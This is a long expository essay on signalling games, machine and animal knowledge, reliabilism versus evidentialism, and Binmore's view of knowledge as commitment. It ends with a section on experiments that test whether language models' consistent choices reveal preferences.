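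Suppose the coin picks state 2 in the first round, the sender draws A, and the receiver draws 2. They win, so the sender's urn for state 2 now has two As and one B, and the receiver's urn for A has two 2s and one 1. Their chance of winning in state 2 rises from 50% to 61%. In state 1 it falls to 42%, because the sender may still send A, and the receiver now tends to answer A with act 2. Their overall chance of winning rises only to 51.4%. But in state 1, there is now a 25% chance that the sender sends B and they win, and a 17% chance that she sends A and they win. She is therefore likely to add more Bs than As to her urn for state 1, and each signal gradually becomes associated with one state.

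We can measure how much information signal A carries by comparing the probability of each state before and after the signal:

$I(A) = \sum_s P(s|A)\,\log_2 \dfrac{P(s|A)}{P(s)}$

A signal that settles which of two equally likely states obtains carries one bit. If every urn has the same balance between its more common and its less common ball, the game develops as follows:

| More common and less common balls | Chance of winning | Probability of the usual state, given the signal | Information |
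| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 8 and 2 | 68% | 80% | 0.28 bits |
| 98 and 2 | 96% | 98% | 0.86 bits |
| In the limit | 100% | 100% | 1 bit |

A receiver who maximised expected utility would always respond to a signal with the act that suits the state it usually accompanies. With 8 and 2 balls in each urn, she would win 80% of the time, while the receiver who draws balls wins 68%. A rational-agent model therefore predicts the receiver's early acts badly. Someone who started watching much later could predict 98% of the acts by assuming that the receiver believes what the signals indicate, although the receiver is still only drawing balls.

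Argiento and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, the share of rounds won approaches 100%. The players are equally likely to end up with either signalling system. This result is not obvious, because the game also has equilibria in which the sender chooses signals without regard to the state and the receiver ignores them. Neither player could then do better by changing her behaviour alone. To show that the players don't get stuck there, the researchers used the quantity

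$Q = x_{1A}\,x_{2B} - x_{1B}\,x_{2A}$

where $x_{1A}$ is the number of As in the sender's urn for state 1, as a share of all her balls, and so on. Q is zero when she is equally likely to send A in both states, so that the signals carry no information. It is 1/4 in one signalling system and −1/4 in the other. The researchers showed that if Q is anything else, another round pushes it further from zero on average. At zero there is no such push, but the randomness of the draws moves Q away from zero anyway. The hardest part of the proof was to rule out other ways of getting stuck, such as one signal dying out.

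The proof covers only two equally likely states. In simulations with unequal probabilities, the receiver sometimes learned to ignore the signal and always choose the act for the more common state. If state 1 occurs 90% of the time, the receiver wins 90% of rounds this way. The sender's signal then has no effect on whether she wins, so she never learns to distinguish the states.

With three states, three signals and three acts, the players can also get partly stuck. The sender might use one signal for both state 1 and state 2, and two interchangeable signals for state 3. The receiver then always wins in state 3 but has to guess between acts 1 and 2 in the other states, so the players win two-thirds of the time. Argiento and colleagues saw outcomes like this in simulations, but learning was so slow that they couldn't tell whether the players would eventually escape. In *Reinforcement learning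 in signaling game*, Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) extended the analysis to any number of states and signals, and proved that learning can settle on any arrangement in which no signal used for more than one state has a synonym. The three-state arrangement meets this condition, so players who rely only on chance and reinforcement may never learn to signal perfectly.

### Vervet alarm calls

Vervet monkeys in Kenya's Amboseli National Park give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. When monkeys on the ground hear a leopard alarm, they run into the trees, where leopards find it harder to ambush them. They look up or run into bushes when they hear an eagle alarm, and look down when they hear a snake alarm. The calls look like a signalling system with three states, but the listeners might have seen the predator themselves.

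Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler tested this in *Monkey responses to three different alarm calls* (1980). They played recorded alarms from a hidden loudspeaker when no predators were around, and filmed the monkeys for ten seconds before and after each call. They used both long and short recordings and, in one set of trials, made all the calls about equally loud. They ran 88 trials in total. When the monkeys were on the ground, at least one of them responded in the following ways:

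| Recorded alarm | Trials | Ran into a tree | Ran into cover | Looked up | Looked down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leopard | 19 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Eagle | 14 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Snake | 19 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 |

The calls alone were therefore enough to produce different responses, although the monkeys often didn't respond as expected. They also looked towards the loudspeaker and scanned their surroundings, as if searching for more evidence.

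Adults gave eagle alarms mainly for martial eagles, while infants also gave them for harmless birds such as pigeons, and even for falling leaves. But infants rarely confused the broad categories. They gave leopard alarms mostly for mammals on the ground, and snake alarms for snakes or long thin objects. The calls carry more information as the monkeys get older, as we would expect if they learned by reinforcement, but the study did not establish how young vervets learn.

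The experiment also left open why monkeys call. A vervet might want the others to know about the leopard, or the sight of a leopard might make her call, as it might make a person scream. Seyfarth and colleagues rejected the idea that the calls express only different levels of arousal, because monkeys still responded differently to each type of call when its length or loudness was changed. But the calls could still be involuntary, with a different one for each of the three kinds of danger.

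Researchers have studied this by varying what the listeners have seen. Cheney and Seyfarth reported in 1990 that macaque mothers who saw food or a threat called no more often when their offspring had not seen it. By contrast, Catherine Crockford and colleagues found in 2012 that wild chimpanzees who saw a model snake were more likely to call if their companions were unaware of it. The chimpanzees may have wanted to inform the others, or they may have been responding to the others' behaviour.

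*Aping Language* (Rendall, 2021) describes how the vervet study inspired a long search for features of human language in animal calls. Forty years after the study, Fischer concluded that primate communication has less in common with human speech than many researchers had hoped. She suggests that primates could learn to interpret sounds long before they could flexibly produce them. Snowdon notes that researchers have found clear evidence of alarms for specific predators in only a few other species, and recommends studying how emotion and motivation affect calls. Whether a leopard alarm works like a word or reflects the caller's emotion and motivation, a listener can benefit from it as long as callers usually give it for leopards.

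### Knowledge as what an agent's information rules out

Game theorists and computer scientists have a definition of knowledge that applies to signals like these. An agent "knows" a proposition E if E is true in every state compatible with the agent's information. If P(s) is the set of states that the agent can't distinguish from s, the agent knows E in the states

$K(E) = \{\,s : P(s) \subseteq E\,\}$

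A lawn with a moisture sensor can be in one of three states: it is being rained on, its sprinkler is on in dry weather, or it is dry. The sensor reads "wet" in the first two and "dry" in the third.

| Proposition | States in which it is true | States in which the sensor "knows" it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The lawn is wet | Rain, sprinkler | Rain, sprinkler |
| It is raining | Rain | None |
| It is not raining | Sprinkler, dry | Dry |

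When the sprinkler is on, it isn't raining, but the sensor doesn't "know" this because it would give the same reading in the rain. It even "knows" that it doesn't know, since it lacks this knowledge in both states that could produce the reading. This kind of knowledge follows the rules of a logic called S5, in which an agent knows only truths, knows everything that follows from what it knows, and always knows whether it knows something.

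The sensor can't be wrong, but only because of how we listed the states. Suppose we add a fourth state, in which it is raining and a broken sensor reads "dry". The reading "dry" is then compatible with rain, so the same sensor no longer "knows" in any state that it isn't raining. An observer who leaves out a possible breakdown will therefore credit the sensor with too much knowledge, even if every reading so far has been correct.

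### Knowledge ascribed to machines

In the 1980s, many AI researchers held that a machine knows a fact only if it stores a sentence expressing that fact or can derive one from other stored sentences. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, called this the interpreted-symbolic-structure approach and contrasted it with his own *situated-automata* approach, which looks at how a machine's state relates to its environment. Kaelbling and Rosenschein, in *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents*, define a variable in a machine as carrying the information that p if p is true in every possible state of the world in which the variable has its present value. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties*, point out that this kind of knowledge can satisfy the rules of S5 without any stored sentences.

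*The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1990) describes a part of a machine that stores a minimum age for someone called Fred. If it holds the number 20, Fred is at least 20. If everyone over 18 can vote, the number also carries the information that Fred can vote, although the machine stores nothing about voting. This matters to engineers because a robot that had to derive such facts by logic might be too slow to act on them.

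Information from different parts of a machine combines easily when the correlations are perfect. If one part carries the information that p and another that q, together they carry the information that both are true. This can fail when the correlations are only probable. For example, a fire might be 90% likely given a smoke detector's signal but only 5% likely once we also know that someone is burning toast. Rosenschein and a colleague therefore had designers set limits on how far a probability could change with further information.

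Kaelbling and Rosenschein ascribe goals to machines in a similar way. On their definition, a machine has the goal p if it carries the information that p would imply the success of its overall purpose. Oddly, this means every machine has every impossible proposition as a goal, because an impossible proposition implies everything. They accept this and ignore such trivial goals, since the definition is meant to help people design machines.

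*What Can Machines Know?* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, 1986) is equally clear that its notion of knowledge is external. A designer uses it to reason about a system, and the system's components can't necessarily answer questions about what they "know". What a designer can ascribe depends on assumptions about the whole system. Suppose a robot, Alice, does not know whether p is true. She does know that if p is true, Bob knows it, and that if p is false, Bob doesn't know that it is false. This seems impossible if p is "it is raining". In dry weather, Bob could tell Alice that he doesn't know it is raining, and she would work out that it isn't, so the two robots would have discovered something about the weather merely by talking. But it is possible if p is "the line between us is working", because Alice can send Bob a message and not hear back. The argument about rain doesn't apply here because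 it assumes that p does not affect whether messages arrive.

The textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) applies this approach to systems with many agents. Together, the agents can have information that none of them has alone. Argiento and colleagues describe a game with four states and two senders. One sender can tell only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and the other only whether it is in {1, 3} or {2, 4}. Neither knows the state, but a receiver who gets accurate signals from both can choose the right act every time. In their simulations, the players always learned to do this.

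Common knowledge, which Lewis required, is much harder to achieve. Suppose two computers must act at the same time, and any message between them might get lost. The sender has no guarantee that its message arrived unless it gets a confirmation, but then the other computer has no guarantee that the confirmation arrived, and so on. Halpern and Moses, in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, prove that practical systems cannot strictly attain common knowledge, though they can often attain weaker versions. This doesn't refute Lewis, who defined common knowledge in terms of what people have reason to believe. The players with urns learn to signal without common knowledge in either sense.

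### What the sensor has and lacks

When the lawn sensor "knows" that the lawn is wet, it meets only one of the three conditions for justified true belief:

| Condition | Does the sensor meet it? |
| --- | --- |
| The proposition is true | Yes, in every state that the designer has included. |
| The agent believes it | No. The sensor has a reading, and the definition does not require a belief. |
| The belief is justified | No. The sensor has no belief to justify and no grounds for trusting its readings. |

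The designer may well be justified in believing that the sensor is reliable, because she has tested it. But that justification belongs to her, not the sensor, which would work just as well if someone had assembled it by accident. Some philosophers hold that a reliable process can be enough to justify a belief, but their view would apply to the sensor only if it had beliefs.

As long as Ruth copies her neighbour, she also "knows" in this sense whether the chance of rain is above 50%, although she has no opinion about the weather. A person can even "know" something she believes is false. If a certain rash occurs only with measles, someone who has the rash but hasn't noticed it carries the information that she has measles, even if she is convinced she is well.

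The definition also gives agents knowledge that real believers lack. Every theorem of mathematics is true in every possible state, so even the lawn sensor counts as knowing them all.

### Whether a signal can be false

Unlike a belief, knowledge in the computer scientists' sense cannot be false. Philosophers disagree about whether simple signals have content that could be false. Suppose that when an infant vervet gives an eagle alarm, the bird overhead is an eagle a quarter of the time and a pigeon the rest. Calling the alarm false when the bird is a pigeon assumes that the alarm means "eagle" rather than "bird".

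In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske argued that a signal carries the information that something is so only if the signal makes it certain, given what the receiver already knows. On this view, even when there is an eagle, the infant's alarm carries only the information that there is a bird, because that is true every time the infant calls.

In *Signals* (2010), Skyrms treats a signal's informational content as a matter of degree, defining it as the way the signal changes the probability of each state. The infant's alarm might raise the probability of an eagle from 1% to 25% and that of a pigeon from 9% to 75%. On this account, a signal carries misinformation if it raises the probability of a state that does not obtain or lowers the probability of the one that does. However, some signals meet this definition even when nothing seems to have gone wrong. If three states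 are equally likely and the sender uses the same signal in states 1 and 2 but not in state 3, the signal raises the probability of each of the first two from a third to a half. When she sends it in state 1, it therefore carries misinformation about state 2, although it correctly rules out state 3.

Skyrms also took each signal to express the proposition that the actual state is one the signal does not rule out. Jonathan Birch objected in 2014 that such a proposition can never be false, because a signal rules out only the states in which nobody sends it.

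Peter Godfrey-Smith, Nicholas Shea and Rosa Cao proposed a different solution in 2018. They look at which states explain why senders and receivers keep using a signal. Vervets presumably keep responding to eagle alarms because doing so sometimes saves them from eagles. Running from pigeons does nothing to keep the practice going. The alarm's content is therefore "eagle", and an alarm for a pigeon is false. This gives signals a standard of correctness without requiring anyone to believe anything, but to apply it an observer has to find out what keeps the practice going, not just how often alarms and eagles occur together.

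Dretske similarly argued in the 1980s that a state can misrepresent something if it has the *function* of indicating it. He discussed bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets guide the bacteria downwards, away from the oxygen in surface water, which would kill them. Bacteria moved to the southern hemisphere swim up towards the oxygen and die. If the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, they misrepresent this in the south, but if it is to indicate magnetic north, they are still accurate and the bacteria were just unlucky. Both descriptions predict the same swimming in both hemispheres.

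## What justification adds to reliability

A lawn sensor has no beliefs to justify. But if a surgeon secretly connected the sensor to someone's brain so that its readings gave the person beliefs about the lawn, those beliefs would be as accurate as the readings. Philosophers disagree about whether this accuracy would be enough to justify the beliefs, or whether the person would also need some reason to trust them.

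### Justified true belief without knowledge

Many philosophers long thought that knowledge was justified true belief. In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) gave two counterexamples. He assumed that a justified belief can be false, and that anything we correctly deduce from a justified belief is also justified.

In Gettier's first example, Smith and Jones apply for the same job. The company's president tells Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith counts ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is true and he has good grounds for it, but he doesn't know it, because he based it on the coins in Jones's pocket.

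In the second example, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although he has no idea where Brown is and picked the city at random. Jones is in fact driving a rented car, but Brown is in Barcelona.

Someone who counted only correct answers would mark Smith right both times. The examples show that a person can believe something true, for good reasons, and still be right by luck. Many philosophers concluded that knowledge requires a better connection between the belief and the fact, and some compared it to the connection between a good instrument and what it measures.

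### Thermometers and reliable processes

David Armstrong compared knowledge to a thermometer reading in *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973). A broken thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is right whenever the temperature happens to be 20. A good thermometer reads 20 only if it is 20 degrees, because laws of nature connect the reading to the temperature. Armstrong thought beliefs we don't infer from other beliefs, such as those we get by looking, count as knowledge if they have the same kind of connection to the facts. The believer doesn't have to know about the connection.

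The best-known theory of this kind is *process reliabilism*, a theory of justification. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) wanted to explain what makes a belief justified without using terms such as "evidence" or "good grounds", which already involve justification. He noticed that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often lead to false beliefs, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning usually lead to true ones. He proposed that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs.

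The theory also explains why some beliefs are more justified than others. If Jones thinks he has seen a mountain goat, his belief is more justified after a good look from 30 yards than after a distant glimpse. On this theory, that is because beliefs formed from a good, close look are true more often.

Reasoning needs a slightly different condition, because even perfect logic can lead from false premises to false conclusions. Goldman requires that a reasoning process usually produces true beliefs when it starts from true ones, and that the beliefs it starts from are justified. He acknowledges that a long chain of reliable steps can be unreliable. For example, if each of five steps is right 90% of the time and any error makes the final belief false, that belief is true only 59% of the time, even though every step may meet his condition.

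On Goldman's theory, people can have justified beliefs that they can't defend. Someone who learned a date from a good book may still be justified in believing it long after forgetting the book. Goldman also thinks that animals and young children can have justified beliefs, even though they have no opinions about where their beliefs come from.

Views like Goldman's are called *externalist* because they allow a belief to be justified by facts that the believer can't discover by reflection. Internalists hold that whatever justifies a belief must be accessible to the believer. Many internalists are also evidentialists, who think that justification depends on the quality of the believer's evidence (Feldman and Conee 1985, *Evidentialism*).

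### Norman, Truetemp and the parrot

The philosopher Laurence BonJour argued in 1980 that a belief can come from a reliable process and still be unjustified. He imagined Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence either way about whether clairvoyance is possible or whether he has it. One day Norman believes, on a hunch, that the US president is in New York, and he is right.

Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, presents BonJour's argument as a dilemma. If Norman thinks he is clairvoyant, he has no reason to think so, and any belief he bases on that is equally unfounded. If he doesn't think he is clairvoyant, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the president is, and he ought to dismiss the hunch. BonJour concludes that Norman's belief about where the president is is irrational in both cases.

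Keith Lehrer's 1990 example puts Armstrong's thermometer inside someone's head. During Mr Truetemp's brain surgery, the surgeon secretly implants a device that measures the temperature very accurately and makes Truetemp think of the result. Truetemp later finds himself thinking that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside. He believes it without checking, and he is right. Lehrer denies that Truetemp knows the temperature, because he has no idea why such thoughts occur to him or whether they are usually correct.

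Norman and Truetemp understand what they believe, unlike a parrot trained to say "red" whenever it sees something red. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Wilfrid Sellars argued that a reliable response like the parrot's isn't knowledge. He held that for a report that something is green to express knowledge, the person making it must also know that her report is a good sign of something green being there. On his view, to say that someone knows something is to place her in a "space of reasons", in which people justify what they say.

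Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's ideas, uses the parrot to ask what it takes to have a concept. Someone who calls a ball red is committed to its being coloured and can't also call it green all over. The parrot makes the right sound but draws no conclusions from it. Brandom therefore thinks the parrot doesn't believe the ball is red, so it has no belief that could be justified.

Brandom is less strict about people who understand what they are saying. He accepts that expert chicken-sexers, who can tell male chicks from female ones without being able to explain how, may have knowledge. But he points out that anyone who credits them with knowledge is herself inferring "this chick is male" from "the expert says this chick is male". The experts' reliability gives *her* a reason to believe them. Similarly, an observer who has checked a hundred of Norman's hunches has an excellent reason to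 believe the next one, although Norman himself may have none.

### What reliabilists say in reply

Goldman noticed in 1979 that reliability isn't quite enough for justification. In one of his examples, Jones's parents falsely tell him that he lost his memory when he was seven and that his apparent memories of that year are mistaken. Jones has good reason to trust them, but he keeps believing the memories, which are genuine. His beliefs are unjustified even though they come from a reliable process. Goldman therefore added the condition that the believer must not have another reliable process available, such as properly weighing his evidence, that would have led him to give up the belief.

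In 1986 he applied this idea to Norman. If Norman were clairvoyant, he would have noticed that his unexplained hunches kept turning out to be true. He has noticed no such pattern, so he has evidence that he isn't clairvoyant, and he ignores it. Truetemp likewise has good evidence that people can't sense the temperature to within half a degree.

Beddor tests this explanation by imagining a clairvoyant baby. Baby Norman sees his mother by the crib, hears the dog, and senses by clairvoyance that his father is in the kitchen. He hasn't lived long enough to expect evidence of such a power, so the lack of it isn't evidence that he has no such power. Beddor is inclined to think that the baby's belief about his father is justified. If so, the original Norman's problem is having evidence against his hunch, rather than lacking evidence for it. But others feel that even the baby's belief about his father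 is less justified than his belief about his mother.

Another reply is that justification depends on where the process came from. Jack Lyons argues that a belief we don't infer from other beliefs is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through a combination of learning and innate constraints, as vision did. This excludes Truetemp's implant. It would also exclude an alien whose species evolved clairvoyance but who was born without it and acquired it an hour later from radioactive waste. Beddor thinks her clairvoyant beliefs would be as justified as her relatives', and it is hard to see why an accident in infancy should make such a difference to an adult's beliefs.

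Goldman's extra condition faces a counterexample from Beddor. A man named Harry sees a tree in good light. He is also very good at predicting what a certain sceptical philosopher would advise, and he admires this philosopher so much that he would follow the advice. If Harry thought about it, he would correctly predict that the philosopher would tell him to suspend judgement about the tree, and he would do so. Goldman's condition then implies that Harry's belief that there is a tree is unjustified, simply because he could have thought about the philosopher. The obvious solution is to count only processes that Harry *should* have used. But the natural view is that someone should use a process when he has good reason to, and Goldman had hoped to explain justification without mentioning reasons.

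Reliabilists can also reject the intuition behind the examples. In *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, Zalabardo argues that BonJour's case depends on a highly questionable idea of what it means to believe rationally and responsibly.

### Animal knowledge and reflective knowledge

Ernest Sosa suggested that the two sides are describing different kinds of knowledge. In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), he compares a belief to an archer's shot. A shot can hit the target, it can show skill, and it can hit the target because of the archer's skill. Suppose a gust of wind blows a well-aimed arrow off course and a second gust blows it back. The shot shows skill and hits the target, but it doesn't hit because of the skill. Similarly, Smith reasoned well and reached a true conclusion about the ten coins, but it was true by coincidence.

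Sosa calls a belief *animal knowledge* if it is true because of the believer's competence. *Reflective knowledge* also requires the believer to have a competent view of how she came to hold the belief and why she can trust it. This distinction allows a compromise about Truetemp. If we count the implant as part of his competence, he has animal knowledge of the temperature but no reflective knowledge.

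Hilary Kornblith thinks that animal knowledge is all there is. In *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature* (2002), he argues that knowledge is a natural category that scientists can study, like gold or acids. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Biologists need to attribute beliefs and desires to some animals to explain what they do. For example, a plover that pretends to have a broken wing to lead a fox away from its nest keeps watching the fox, and changes its behaviour if the fox doesn't follow.
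2. To explain how a species of such animals survives, biologists also need to say that its members have a reliable capacity for forming true beliefs.
3. So reliably produced true belief plays an important role in scientific explanations, and this is what knowledge is, in people as well as in plovers.

Kornblith doubts that reflection deserves a special status. When a person reflects on whether to trust her eyes, she forms further beliefs through processes that may also be unreliable. If her first belief needed support from a second, the second would presumably need support from a third. People are also often wrong about their own reasons. In a 1977 study, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose among identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but they said they had chosen it for its quality.

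These are good reasons not to assume that someone who can defend a belief is more reliable than someone who can't, but they don't show that reflection never helps. A person who knows she sees poorly at dusk can drive more slowly then, even if she is sometimes wrong about why she buys stockings.

The first step of Kornblith's argument also matters here, because the plover has animal knowledge only if it has beliefs. A critic could say that a fixed set of responses to foxes would keep its chicks just as safe. The magnets in Dretske's bacteria help them survive, but few people would say that bacteria believe anything. Kornblith therefore needs evidence about how flexibly plovers respond, as well as evidence that their responses usually work.

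### What accuracy is evidence of

Suppose 100 people each make a long series of forecasts. Twenty have studied the subject and have good reasons for what they believe. Another twenty have had a reliable sensor in their heads since birth. They find themselves with the right beliefs but have no evidence about whether to trust them. The other sixty are guessing. An observer picks someone at random and finds that almost all of her forecasts were correct.

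| | Chance that her beliefs are justified, before seeing her record | After seeing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If reliability is enough | 40% | Nearly 100% |
| If she needs reasons | 20% | About 50% |

The record practically rules out guessing. If reliability is enough for justification, the observer has learned what she wanted to know. If justification requires reasons, the record is still some evidence, because it has raised the probability of justification from 20% to 50%. But a longer record of the same kind wouldn't raise it further, because the people with sensors are just as accurate as the people who have studied.

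The figure of nearly 100% assumes that the person has no evidence against her own reliability and that her record covers many separate beliefs. If she had such evidence, like the adult Norman, Goldman would deny that she was justified, and her forecasts wouldn't show whether she had it. Ann might have won a thousand bets because six was her lucky number, but she had only one accurate belief about the coin. Picking probabilities by lucky numbers is unreliable, so even a reliabilist should say that her belief was unjustified.

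A person's beliefs may be justified even if most of them are false. In an example that goes back to Stewart Cohen in the 1980s, a demon gives someone a lifetime of deceptive experiences, so that she seems to see coffee cups and trees that aren't there. Almost all her beliefs are false, but many philosophers think they are as justified as ours because her experiences are the same. Some reliabilists agree that they are justified, since her eyesight would be reliable in normal conditions, while others call them blameless but unjustified. If they are justified, we could learn little about how well she reasons from a model that failed to predict her success at finding coffee cups.

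### Two forecasters and a stuck dial

Being able to assess a reliable source, rather than just having one, can change how someone behaves, but usually only when something goes wrong. For example, two forecasters in different towns might each read a dial every morning to predict whether it will rain. The dials are right 95% of the time when working, but on 1% of mornings the needle sticks, and a stuck dial is right only half the time.

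One forecaster never checks her dial. The other checks every morning that the needle moves freely and, if it doesn't, uses a spare dial that is also right 95% of the time.

| | Dial working (99% of mornings) | Dial stuck (1%) | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never checks | 95% | 50% | 94.55% |
| Checks | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Over 1,000 mornings, we should expect the first forecaster to be right about 945 times and the second 950 times. This gap is small enough that the forecaster who never checks would have the better record by chance about three times in ten. The expected gap would reach twice its standard deviation only after about 20,000 mornings, or more than fifty years.

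Someone who deliberately jammed both dials could tell the two forecasters apart in only 20 mornings. The forecaster who never checks would be right about 10 times, and the one who checks about 19 times. With a pass mark of 16, each would have less than a 1% chance of being misclassified.

An ordinary record also includes some lucky successes. On about five mornings in 1,000, the first forecaster's dial will be stuck and her forecast will be right anyway. If the needle is stuck at "rain" and it does rain, she has a true belief from a usually reliable source, but she doesn't know that it will rain, much as in Gettier's cases. These forecasts count toward her score just as her other correct ones do.

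Some philosophers would say that her belief fails to *track* the rain, since she would have believed the same thing even if the day were going to be dry. Roush, in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Survival*, argues that tracking makes knowledge more valuable than mere true belief. Socrates said that a true belief about which road leads to Larissa would get a traveller there just as well as knowledge. Roush replies that the traveller might meet a sophist who tries to mislead him, or find the road closed for repairs. Someone whose belief tracks the truth is better prepared for such changes. But Roush doesn't require the traveller to have conscious access to any reasons, so his success after a change would be evidence of tracking, not necessarily of reasoning.

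A reliabilist's verdict on the forecaster who never checks depends on how we describe the process behind her belief. If the process is "reading the dial", it is right 94.55% of the time, and her belief is justified even when the needle is stuck. If the process is "reading a stuck dial", it is right half the time, and her belief is unjustified. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raised this difficulty, known as the *generality problem*, for reliabilism as a whole. Goldman's preference for broad, everyday descriptions of processes suggests "reading the dial", but we can't determine from her record which description to use.

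The test with jammed dials shows whether a forecaster's predictions depend on the condition of her instrument, but not whether she has reasons for her beliefs. A machine built to switch to a spare dial whenever the needle stuck would pass. The forecaster who never checks her dial would fail, but she might have read a careful study showing that it is right about 95% of the time. An evidentialist could then say that her beliefs are justified.

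More varied tests would provide better evidence. We could leave the needle free but tell the forecasters that the manufacturer had recalled the dials, or show them that a neighbour's dial gave a different reading. A forecaster who understood why she trusted her dial should respond sensibly in both cases, whereas a switch that only detects stuck needles would respond in neither. The most informative tests are those that nobody prepared for, as is also true when testing a machine that might be looking up its replies.

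### Knowledge as commitment

Both sides of this dispute assume that knowledge requires some connection to the truth, but the game theorist Ken Binmore does not. In passages that Weymark quotes, Binmore proposes that to know something is to act as though one could not be wrong about it. Knowledge in this sense "need neither be justified nor true", and Binmore doesn't classify it as a kind of belief.

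Binmore separates knowledge from belief. In his account, a person *knows* the assumptions that make up her model of a situation, and has *beliefs* about how likely the possibilities in the model are. The forecaster who never checks might believe that there is a 70% chance of rain, while taking for granted in her model that the needle moves freely. An observer could discover this assumption from her choices. If she cares about being right but wouldn't pay a penny for a device that warned her of a stuck needle, she is acting as though the needle can't stick.

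Commitment also affects how she responds to evidence. Suppose the needle hasn't moved for a week, and the chance of this is 1 in 1,000 if the dial is working and close to 1 if it is stuck. Someone who had given a stuck dial a probability of 1% would now raise it to

$\dfrac{0.01 \times 1}{0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.001} \approx 0.91$

But if she had given it a probability of zero, the top line would be zero, and the probability would stay zero whatever she saw. Binmore accepts that commitment means ignoring the contradiction. If contradictions accumulate, she can replace the whole model, while admitting that she is being inconsistent.

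People can't consider every possibility before each decision, so any usable model has to take some things for granted. Binmore thinks scientists do the same. Mathematicians call a statement an axiom to show that they will treat it as true for the purpose at hand, and when they argue by contradiction, they temporarily commit themselves to statements they intend to refute.

His proposal also applies to treating other people as rational. If two players in a game "know" that they are both rational, and one of them makes a move that no rational player would make, the other still treats her as rational. Her behaviour counts against her being rational, so he isn't inferring her rationality from it.

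Weymark interprets these commitments as fictions in Vaihinger's sense, useful but known to be false. He also considers Binmore's decision-maker a fiction, because no real person is completely committed to her model or can do all the calculations instantly and without error. Weymark contrasts this with the decision theorist James Joyce's view that an agent's attitudes in a simple model are her best estimates of what she would think if she could consider everything. These estimates may be wrong, but she doesn't know that they are.

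Weymark's reading fits some commitments better than others. If the forecaster knows that needles sometimes stick and ignores this to keep her planning simple, she is using a fiction. But if she has never thought about it, she doesn't know that her assumption is false. Her assumption this morning, that the needle is free *today*, is usually true and easy for her to check, so it is more like a hypothesis than a fiction under Vaihinger's distinction.

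Binmore's definition makes knowledge much easier to infer from behaviour, because it only requires someone to act consistently on an assumption. But it doesn't distinguish knowing something from being stubbornly wrong about it. If one forecaster always acts as if the dial works and another always acts as if it is broken, they both "know", although one of them must be mistaken. Omar could "know" from his horoscope that it will rain just as well as Petra could from the forecast. Smith's luck about the coins would no longer matter either. We could therefore learn from a forecaster's choices what she knows in Binmore's sense and still have no reason to act on her forecast.

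## Consistent choices and accurate answers in language models

A language model is a program trained to predict what comes next in a text, and developers usually train it further to answer questions helpfully. Some researchers have concluded from these models' consistent choices that they have preferences. One might also infer that a model understands whatever it predicts accurately, or that it has good grounds for its true answers. Experiments provide evidence about all three inferences. Most used models from 2025 or earlier, which developers have since replaced with stronger ones, so the percentages in this section may not hold for current models.

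### From consistent choices to preferences

Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, tested 39 models for consistency in the way economists test shoppers. The models rated five moral claims from 0 to 5, including the claim that withholding the truth to prevent emotional harm is acceptable. They could give any ratings in the first round, but in each of the next 160 rounds they had to pick one of 100 sets of five ratings, all of which satisfied a constraint much like a budget. An extension of Afriat's theorem implies that a utility function can explain all of a model's choices only if those choices satisfy the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

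No model came close to perfect consistency, so Seror compared each one with 1,000 simulated choosers who picked at random from the same options. Seven models were more consistent than at least 95% of the random choosers. Luck alone would produce about two such models out of 39, so some of the seven probably chose systematically. But their efficiency scores were 0.33 to 0.42, while a perfectly consistent chooser would score 1. Seror warns that the scores may be too low, because the 100 options often left out the answer a model would have preferred.

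Other details make the result look weaker. Five models were less consistent than 95% of the random choosers. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models, passed, while the far larger Llama 3.1 405B failed. Llama 3.2 1B rated every claim 0 when it could answer freely, but the utility function fitted to its later choices puts its ideal ratings between 2.2 and 2.8. For all seven models that passed, the ideal ratings lie between 2.2 and 3.1, near the middle of the scale. Ideal ratings fitted to random choices would probably be there too, since the constraints push about equally towards both ends. Seror suggests that the models may be imitating the moral talk in their training data, and does not claim that they understand morality.

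Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found much more consistency with simpler questions. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options. Then they fitted a utility to each outcome, with a mean μ and a variance σ² to allow for noise. The probability of choosing x over y is

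$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\dfrac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

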